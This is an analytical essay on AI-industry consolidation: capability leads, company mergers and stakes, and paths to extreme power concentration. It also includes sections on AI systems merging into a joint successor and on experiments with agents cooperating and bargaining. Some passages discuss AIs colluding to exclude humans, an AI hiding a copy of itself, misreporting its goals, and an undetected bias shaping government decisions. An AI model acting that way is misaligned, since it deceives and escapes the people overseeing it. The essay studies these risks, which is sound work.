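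All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models stronger than anything it sold, the first of which finished training in July. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. If a developer's best internal model were four months ahead of its public one, a rival three months behind the public model would be seven months behind the internal one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a factor of almost four. The rival may have unreleased models too, so the gap could be smaller.

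The lead has also passed from one company to another. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up in the same way only in late 2025, and then overtook OpenAI's. On this reading, both companies had the same one-off speed-up at different times, and no feedback loop is needed to explain Anthropic's. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its attribution of the speed-up to AI deserves some weight. Still, OpenAI's earlier speed-up did not keep it in the lead.

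It is hard to say how much a factor of two or four would matter. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for temperature. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents can reliably finish has grown much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. If so, a lag of a few months matters less in practice than the table of doubling times implies.

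### How rivals catch up

A follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell access to that model. It could still use the model to help develop better ones, and secrecy would be worthwhile if this sped up its progress enough.

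Staff who leave take ideas with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now sells the highest-scoring model on Raschka's index. The leader can't easily stop people from remembering what worked, but it can limit how many people know. Anthropic withheld the details of its speed-up partly because publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as one of its founders put it in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Departing staff would take fewer secrets with them if AI did most of the research and fewer people needed to understand it.

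Shortages of chips and electricity slow a leader that has more AI researchers than it can run experiments for. A follower with fewer ideas but enough chips can then catch up. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, so a six-month software lead may end before the leader can turn it into a lead in anything physical.

But a chip shortage protects whoever already has chips. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading one. A rival short of chips could copy the leader's model perfectly and still run far fewer copies of it. By Epoch AI's reasoning, it would also have less compute to train its next model.

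### Buying rivals, ignoring them or alarming them

Increasing returns give a leader a reason to absorb rivals for their compute. In Epoch AI's model with *c* at 1, output rises with the square of total compute. The organisations with 60 and 40 units produce 3,600 and 1,600 separately, for a total of 5,200. Under one owner, they would produce 10,000. They could get part of this gain by sharing a model under licence, as long as each trusted the other to keep supplying it.

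A leader that is growing fast enough may not bother to buy the follower. If it doubles every two years, it needs almost 18 months to add the follower's 40 units by itself, so buying the follower saves a lot of time. If it doubles every six months, it needs less than four and a half months, which may be less than it would take to agree on a price and get regulatory approval. The fastest-growing leader might therefore absorb the fewest rivals, though it might still buy those that own something it could not build quickly, such as power stations or chip factories.

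Rivals may act before a lead becomes decisive. In Fearon's analysis, a rapid shift in power, such as a widening lead, can make a declining state attack while it still has a chance. A government that expected to be helpless in a year might sabotage the leader's data centres, steal its models or cut off supplies it needs. Secrecy makes misjudgement more likely. If outsiders don't know how good a developer's unreleased models are, rivals may overestimate its lead and attack, or underestimate it and turn down reasonable terms.

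## Could AI systems merge with each other?

A weaker rival may turn down good terms because it can't trust the stronger one to keep them. AI systems might be able to avoid this commitment problem by building a joint successor that pursues both sides' goals, and handing everything over to it.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared merging between AIs with the choice two companies face between trading and merging. A merger saves companies much of the cost of dealing with each other, but the merged company has to supervise its staff for as long as it lasts. Two AIs that merged by building a joint successor would need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

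The proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the AI wants it. The successor maximises a weighted sum of the two AIs' scores. Suppose the AIs can choose between three plans.

| Plan | First AI's score | Second AI's score | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
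| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, the successor chooses C, which is neither AI's favourite. It chooses C whenever the first AI's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The case for adding up scores rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies to a machine with several masters. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one side without being worse for the other. If both sides agree on how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some fixed weighted sum of their scores. On a graph with one AI's score on each axis, plans A, B and C and all the lotteries between them fill a triangle. The Pareto-optimal choices lie on the two outer edges, from A to C and from C to B. For each point on those edges, there are weights for which no other point in the triangle has a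 higher weighted sum.

### Who gets how much weight

The weights depend on what each AI could get without a deal, and the theorem does not determine them. Suppose the AIs could fight instead, with the winner getting 10 and each side losing 1 from the fighting. If the first AI has a 0.7 chance of winning, it expects 6 from a war and the second expects 2, so both prefer C. If the first AI is certain to win, it expects 9 and will refuse C. It will insist on a lottery between plans A and C with at least an even chance of A. An even lottery gives the first AI an average of 9 and the second 4, and a successor would be willing to run it only if the first AI's weight were 0.8.

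When two AIs merge as equals, neither absorbs the other. But the more unequal their bargaining power, the more the merger resembles absorption, because the successor mostly pursues the stronger AI's goals.

One commenter objected that dividing the gains is a major obstacle to human cooperation and would be one for AIs too. Dai replied that enforcing deals is usually the bigger problem, as with shirking and office politics in large companies. Dai also suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could apply a formula for splitting the gains. They would still have to agree on the formula, and each would have a reason to misreport its goals. In the example, the second AI might claim that it barely valued C, to get a better chance of plan B.

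### Would merging AIs need laws?

Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, and one of his conclusions was a reply to Hanson. Hanson had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to offer and mainly need the locals to respect their property. He thought people could prosper if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect anyone.

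The other conclusion is that AIs that people can shut down or change, which researchers call corrigible, could miss out on the advantages of merging and lose to less controllable competitors. The people in charge of a corrigible AI would want the same power over any successor formed by a merger. An AI that was not corrigible, or that answered to different people, would seemingly have to refuse. Two corrigible AIs might still merge if the people in charge of them agreed to control the successor jointly, but those people would first have to settle their differences.

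The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Dai and compared AIs to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought one another yet divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas between them more or less peacefully. A Native American would have been badly mistaken to expect protection from the treaties and balance of power that kept the peace among Europeans. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find a similar way to exclude humans, even if the AIs have different designs, goals and owners and are competing fiercely.

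The analogy with colonial powers is a better argument against relying on law than for expecting AIs to merge. Those powers never merged, and their laws and treaties with each other often did little for outsiders. If AIs behaved the same way, people could lose out even if merging were impossible.

### Can goals be added together?

Today's AIs are neural networks, and nobody can read a utility function out of one and add it to another's. One sceptic compared AIs inspecting each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai answered that an AI might need only to isolate the part of its network that encodes its goals. Two AIs could then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the outputs of those parts. If some AIs' goals were too entangled with the rest of the network, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete them. AIs could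 also negotiate a compromise and build a successor to pursue it, but they would have to make the successor pursue the agreed goals reliably, which human developers cannot yet do.

Developers already merge models by combining their trained parameters. Matthew Barnett doubts that this reliably produces one agent that pursues the goals of both original models.

Some goals do not suit a weighted sum even when they are explicit. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI's goal is to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. A smaller share is worth nothing to either. A successor that added up their scores with equal weights would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. They could instead toss a coin that both trusted and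 build a successor with only the winner's goal, which would give each a nearly 50 per cent chance of success.

Different beliefs can also keep AIs from merging. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination and would pay to try it. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination only a 45 per cent chance and leave the safe shut, because neither guess would seem worth the price. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

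Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out that the successor should instead use each side's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that side. It should also change the weight it gives each side over time, multiplying it by the probability that side had given to what the successor then observed.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this before they see the cake. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, but one that follows Critch's rule can. If the weights start equal and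 the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

Small differences in foresight add up. If one side assigns a probability of 0.6 to each event that occurs and the other assigns 0.4, the first side's weight is 58 times the second's after ten observations. A merger on equal terms could therefore end up serving almost only the side with the more accurate beliefs. Both sides might accept this in advance, because each expects its own beliefs to be the more accurate ones.

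### Would AIs keep their agreements?

Another objection is that AIs may break promises more easily than people. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from punishment. An AI could hand over its assets to the successor while keeping a secret copy of itself, with its old goals, on a distant computer. A hidden copy would be less dangerous if the successor controlled nearly all the chips and factories, but the parties could not be sure beforehand that it would.

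Dai's general reply is that AI developers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, that some of these will be much better at coordination than humans, and that competition will favour them. Barnett questioned the last step, because competition can also favour those who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument is about cooperation with some way to ensure it is mutual.

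Barnett also expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually. In that case, power would concentrate gradually too, and people could see the harm coming and respond. By the time AIs could coordinate almost perfectly, humans would already have handed them control, and smarter successors could deal with the problem. Critics replied that people often see a danger and still fail to act, as with climate change, and that there may be no solution left once humans have given up control.

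### How AI agents cooperate today

Experiments have so far tested parts of what a merger would require, such as handing decisions to a common agent or finding a compromise. Many use the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four such games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows simulated results as users switch to the models that earn the most points.

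| Arrangement | Share of gain achieved | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners who can see each other's record | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The mediator comes closest to a merger. The models proposed mediators with published plans and voted for one, and then each model decided whether to let the mediator choose its move. But the experiment guaranteed that the mediator would follow its plan, and each model that used it gave up control of only one move. AIs that merged would have to provide that guarantee themselves and give up control of all their decisions.

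More capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated much less when it reasoned step by step. Models also differ widely. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human players, who cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than the human players or never cooperated.

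AIs might trust each other more if they could read each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, agents wrote programs that could read their opponents' code. When the researchers simulated competition between types of agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents. All these programs were short and written in ordinary code, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI could verify the goals of a neural network.

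Copies of the same model don't automatically cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models decide how much of a ten-point allowance to put into a shared pot, and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less when told it was facing itself. With reworded instructions, the difference shrank to 0.5 points. By contrast, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling agents how similar they are can lead them to cooperate.

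### How AI agents bargain today

Agents can also miss a compromise that would suit everyone. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups in separate roles. One representative chose a plan to put to the vote, and if anyone voted no, each group got a fallback payoff. In one game the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The proposer could have offered 57, 47 and 50, which was better than the fallback for every group, but it offered 77, 33 and 71, and the second group's representative voted no.

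Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited all three groups. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. Choosing plans at random would have done about as well, because half the available plans would have benefited everyone. In earlier games that Ali ran with GPT-4.1 under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left one group worse off. Two agents can therefore make themselves better off and a third worse off without merging, as Kokotajlo's colonial powers did.

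Two agents negotiating on their own can also reach a deal that wastes much of what they could have gained. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96 per cent of the time, but the average deal wasted a fifth of the value available. In 77 per cent of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

A stronger agent may also get better terms without the other side noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In the version where the trades were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, some employees were given a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Employees still rated the two models' deals as equally fair.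 If the same happened in a merger, the people behind the weaker AI might accept a small weight in the successor's goals and believe the deal was fair.

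## Are AI developers consolidating now?

In a forum post called *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel predicted that mergers and joint ventures might reduce about a dozen major AI companies to two or three within two years. The post seems to date from the second half of 2024, because it mentions Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory that opened in June of that year, and a commenter treated 2027 to 2029 as three to five years away. The two-year period had therefore ended, or nearly ended, by December 2026.

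Gietelink Oldenziel thought that compute mattered most, that rivals could copy OpenAI's methods within 6 to 12 months, and that large technology firms could easily take whatever small ones invented. If so, developers would have to pool their resources to keep up. He suggested that xAI might join Meta, Anthropic and SSI might join Google, and OpenAI might join Microsoft and Apple. None of these mergers has happened.

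Whether he got the number right depends on who counts as a major player. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names three dominant developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* lists six leading American developers, adding Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and describes their models as very similar in quality. Amazon and the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also train strong models, which makes ten. The forecast came true if only the first three count, though they did not become dominant by buying the others. If all ten count, there are nearly as many developers as when he wrote, and none of them has taken over another.

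### Mergers among Elon Musk's companies

The largest completed merger involving one of these developers joined two companies that Elon Musk already ran. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. In 2025, xAI had bought his social network, X, for $33 billion, according to CNA's *Musk suggests Tesla investor vote on xAI investment, rules out merger*. SpaceX also obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool.

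Tesla, Musk's car company, may merge with SpaceX, xAI's new parent. In July 2025 Musk answered "No" when asked whether Tesla's investors should support a merger with xAI. By October 2026 he was telling analysts that merging Tesla with SpaceX would be a good idea, partly because the two could cooperate on "developing superintelligence software", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). Committees of directors from each company are negotiating an exchange of shares. On 3 December Tesla's chair told shareholders that the talks had progressed but had not yet produced an agreement, according to CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*. The merged company would be worth about $3.5 trillion. Owners of more than half of Tesla's shares would have to approve the merger. SpaceX's American defence contracts and Tesla's dependence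 on China could also cause difficulties with regulators, according to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*.

Companies controlled by the same person are not rivals in the usual sense. Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so when SpaceX bought xAI, he gained no new control and customers lost no independent competitor. A merger with Tesla could change more, because Musk owns less than a fifth of Tesla and its other shareholders can still outvote him. They would lose that power if the merged company kept SpaceX's distribution of votes, which gives Musk voting control.

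### Hiring the team and leaving the company

Large firms have absorbed competitors mainly through reverse acquihires, such as Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) gives the sums for most of the deals below.

| Absorber and start-up | Sum | What moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | Almost all the staff, and a licence | The company and its investors |
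| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | Not disclosed | The chief executive and much of the team, and a licence | The company, with a smaller staff |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | The founders and some researchers, and a licence | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | About $14.3 billion | The chief executive and some staff, and a 49 per cent stake | The company and its other owners |
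| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and leading engineers, and a licence | The product and most of the staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $20 billion | Some executives, and a licence to the chip designs | The company |

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had trained models of their own, and by August 2024 each had lost its leaders to a larger firm. These deals removed possible frontier developers, but they happened before Gietelink Oldenziel's two years had properly begun. The later deals involved start-ups in other lines of business. Scale AI prepared training data, Windsurf made a coding tool and Groq designed chips for running models. The sums have grown, but the money has gone to firms that supply the leading developers or build on their models.

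When a developer takes only part of a start-up, the rest can still be valuable to another company. Within days of Google's deal, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product and customers. A leading developer that absorbs a shared supplier can also destroy part of what it paid for. Scale AI had been useful to many developers partly because none of them controlled it, and after Meta took its stake, some customers that competed with Meta moved their work elsewhere.

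The five deals with known sums cost about $40 billion in total. Anthropic raised more than twice that when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The leading developers have become so expensive that few companies could buy one, even if its owners were willing to sell.

### Renting compute from a competitor

Cloud companies have instead bought minority stakes in the leading developers and become their suppliers. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. When Anthropic listed, Google, Microsoft,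 Nvidia and four other chip companies bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this money circulates. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on computing from the same company, and the company records that spending as revenue. When the developer's value rises, the cloud company also records a profit on its stake. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded about $28.7 billion in similar gains.

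Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, so the commitment equals about thirteen years' revenue at that rate. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that an earlier total, from the company's stock-market filing, was $657 billion, of which it must pay $498 billion even if it never uses the capacity. The suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which all have their own AI models to sell.

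Sharma argues that such ties let companies consolidate while appearing to compete. A developer that might have displaced a cloud company depends on it instead, and new cloud companies find it harder to win the most important customers. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) also argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon hold the real power, because they can profit whichever model a business chooses. Microsoft and Meta have both cut their staff's use of Anthropic's Claude in favour of in-house models.

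Anthropic is still an ally of the cloud companies if the test of absorption is whether the weaker party can refuse the stronger one's demands. Its suppliers compete with one another, so none can dictate its plans by threatening to withhold compute. Those that own shares in Anthropic would also lose money by ruining it. But Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts, so its freedom to refuse depends on earning enough to pay for them. Microsoft owns part of both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, so when one takes customers from the other, Microsoft gains less than an investor in only the winner would.

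### Shares of revenue, usage and compute

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If they were the only two developers, the $68 billion and $50 billion figures would give Anthropic 58 per cent of the market. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. It also leaves out Google, whose share is hard to estimate because it sells its models alongside so much else.

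Usage figures are older but cover more companies. In 2025 Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). These figures seem to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,049, and the remaining 23 per cent could add at most 409. In 2023 OpenAI had half the market, which alone gave an index of at least 2,500. Concentration had therefore fallen by 2025, and Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader, but the index was still above the American regulators' threshold of 1,800.

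Open-weight models have since gained share in this market. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies, they accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Respondents expected that share to reach 41 per cent within another year. The survey measured use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Open-weight models are cheaper, so their share of spending must be smaller than their share of use.

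Compute may be more concentrated than usage, but the evidence is thin. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). If those three had equal shares and all other companies had tiny ones, the index would be only about 1,480, but it would be much higher if one company held most of that two-thirds. New spending also comes mainly from a few firms. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year before, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year.

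These firms rent much of their compute to others, so their share of the chips overstates their share of the AI that people use. Chip share may better indicate which firms could cut off others' access to compute.

### New laboratories, free models and public money

Since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, other former staff have also founded competitors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, co-founded SSI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. Investors have therefore been willing to fund new entrants before they had much to sell. But neither laboratory is among the three or the six leading developers, and larger firms can absorb parts of them by hiring their staff instead of buying them. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, failed, and then hired its chief executive.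 Two of Thinking Machines' founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Chinese developers limit what the leaders can charge, because their best open-weight models are only months behind. The leading American companies have also been undercutting each other, with discounts of up to 75 per cent. Persuasion interprets these price cuts as a bet that the survivors will gain a monopoly, as Google did in internet search. Standard Oil's rivals could reopen a refinery after a price war, and open-weight models are even harder to eliminate. If Moonshot went bankrupt, anybody with enough chips could still run the models it has published. But nobody would be obliged to train the next one, so a leader that outlasted its competitors might still widen its lead.

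The stock market has given some developers a way to pay for compute without selling themselves to another company. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first specialist frontier developer to list. It sold its shares at $83 each and raised more than $107 billion, including the private sale, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion after listing in June. A commenter replying to Gietelink Oldenziel had anticipated this, writing that if AI succeeded well enough to justify computing systems costing $200 billion, developers might be able to finance them individually and would not need to merge. Otherwise they might stop scaling up for a while, which would not require a merger either.

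Even $107 billion covers only about 12 per cent of Anthropic's commitments, so the rest must come from customers, lenders or more investors. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year, but growth had been much faster earlier in 2026. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's growth just enough that its compute commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

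### Would a crash let the largest firms buy the rest?

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI collapse like that of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Mint had similarly argued in January that if investors lost confidence, start-ups would have to sell cheaply, while large technology firms could rely on profits from their other businesses and acquire staff and technology.

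A fall in share prices makes a rival cheaper for a buyer paying in cash, but a buyer paying with its own shares benefits only if the rival loses a larger percentage of its value than the buyer does. Suppose a cloud company worth $3 trillion buys a developer worth $300 billion with its own shares. The price is a tenth of the buyer's value, and it is still a tenth if both companies lose 30 per cent. If the developer loses 60 per cent and the buyer 30, the price falls to $120 billion out of $2.1 trillion, or less than 6 per cent.

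The large cloud companies and Anthropic both lost value in the autumn of 2026. According to Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts*, the cloud companies' shares were 27 per cent below their peak by early November. The fall spread over the following weeks, and Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in a single week. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by 35 to 40 per cent, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after 5 November. If that drop is comparable with the fall in the cloud companies' shares, Anthropic became only 11 to 18 per cent cheaper for a cloud company paying in shares.

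Anthropic then sold all the shares it offered during the market fall, at a price above the range it had first proposed. *Off the Rails* (Fat Tail Daily, 2026) reports that the shares were trading below that price a week later, but Anthropic had already raised the money. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and still has to raise funds privately. No leading developer sold itself to a larger firm between the start of October and early December.

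This counts only slightly against Wheeler, whose warning is about a bust. Share prices fell in 2026, but investors kept financing the leading developers. Absorption after a bust can also take years. Seven groups controlled most American railroads by 1906, thirteen years after the panic that bankrupted many lines.

AI may not follow the railroads closely, partly because the likely buyers of a failed developer are also heavily exposed to AI. If a developer failed, the cloud companies' stakes in it would fall in value and they would lose a major customer. Alphabet already spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during its latest reported quarter, its second shortfall in a row, according to Common Dreams. The assets also lose their usefulness faster. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s,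 whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years. A buyer therefore could not wait long for demand to recover, and might care more about a failed developer's staff, customers and electricity supply than about its chips.

Companies that rent out AI computing power are probably more likely than the leading developers to need rescuing first. One of them, CoreWeave, has to pay 16 per cent interest on long-term debt, according to Common Dreams. If companies like it failed, the large cloud companies could buy their data centres, and developers would have fewer independent places to rent compute. A developer that later ran out of money might then owe most of its debt to a few cloud companies, and one of those could take over the developer by cancelling the debt, without needing much cash.

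## How could absorption lead to catastrophic concentration of power?

A company that bought every other AI developer would still have to pay taxes and obey the courts, and the police could arrest its chief executive. To gain power that nobody could check, its leaders would have to capture the state or become strong enough to ignore it.

Rose Hadshar works at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the 2025 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, she warns that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets a stricter definition with three conditions. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest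 or reverse it. A company could have a monopoly on AI without meeting either of the last two.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing inside a data centre. One of his worries is that a dictator or a rogue company might control it and gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole", as quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He treats the concentration of wealth as a separate danger, which could arise even if the country traded peacefully with everyone else. Neither Amodei nor Hadshar gives probabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with how much power AI companies already have, which he thinks came about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

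### What a dominant organisation would still need

To gain unaccountable power on this scale, an organisation would need to control the best AI, have enough automation to do without most human workers and soldiers, capture or bypass the government, and remove any rivals still able to resist. Absorbing rivals would help more with some of these than with others.

| Requirement | How absorbing rivals could help | How a group could manage without it |
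|---|---|---|
| Control of the best AI | Adds compute and removes the owners of comparable models | Improve faster than everyone else, or seize the leading developer |
| Independence from workers and soldiers | Helps little | Automate its own work and forces |
| Control of the government, or freedom from it | Leaves officials with no other supplier | Stage a coup, or already be the government |
| No rivals able to resist | Removes them directly | Disarm them, outgrow them or divide the world with them |

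AI developers depend on other companies for chips, so buying up developers would not be enough to control the best AI. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Either company could cut off a developer that alarmed it or its government. A developer that gained control of such a supplier could cut off its competitors.

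Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex AI, to illustrate how absorption could concentrate power. In 2029 Apex automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, which would give the merged company 60 per cent of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives could openly seize control, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts and evaluates most of the council's decisions.

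Apex already has a lot of influence before the merger. But its AI has a bias that less advanced models can't detect, and Paradox is the company most likely to have a model good enough to find it. After the merger, Paradox has no reason to look. If Paradox also held two seats on the council, the merged company would have a majority. The story is only an illustration, and it depends on officials letting one supplier provide both their advice and the means of checking it.

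### Fewer people who can refuse

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. People in organisations like these can refuse orders, warn outsiders or resign. Suppose a chief executive wants to do something illegal, and each person who has to help has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 500 helpers, the chance that nobody reports it is less than 1 per cent. It rises to 37 per cent with 100 helpers and 90 per cent with ten. Real colleagues influence one another, so a whole office may keep quiet, or one resignation may set off others.

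Staff can also overrule the people formally in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. If AI had been doing most of their work, the threat would have been much weaker.

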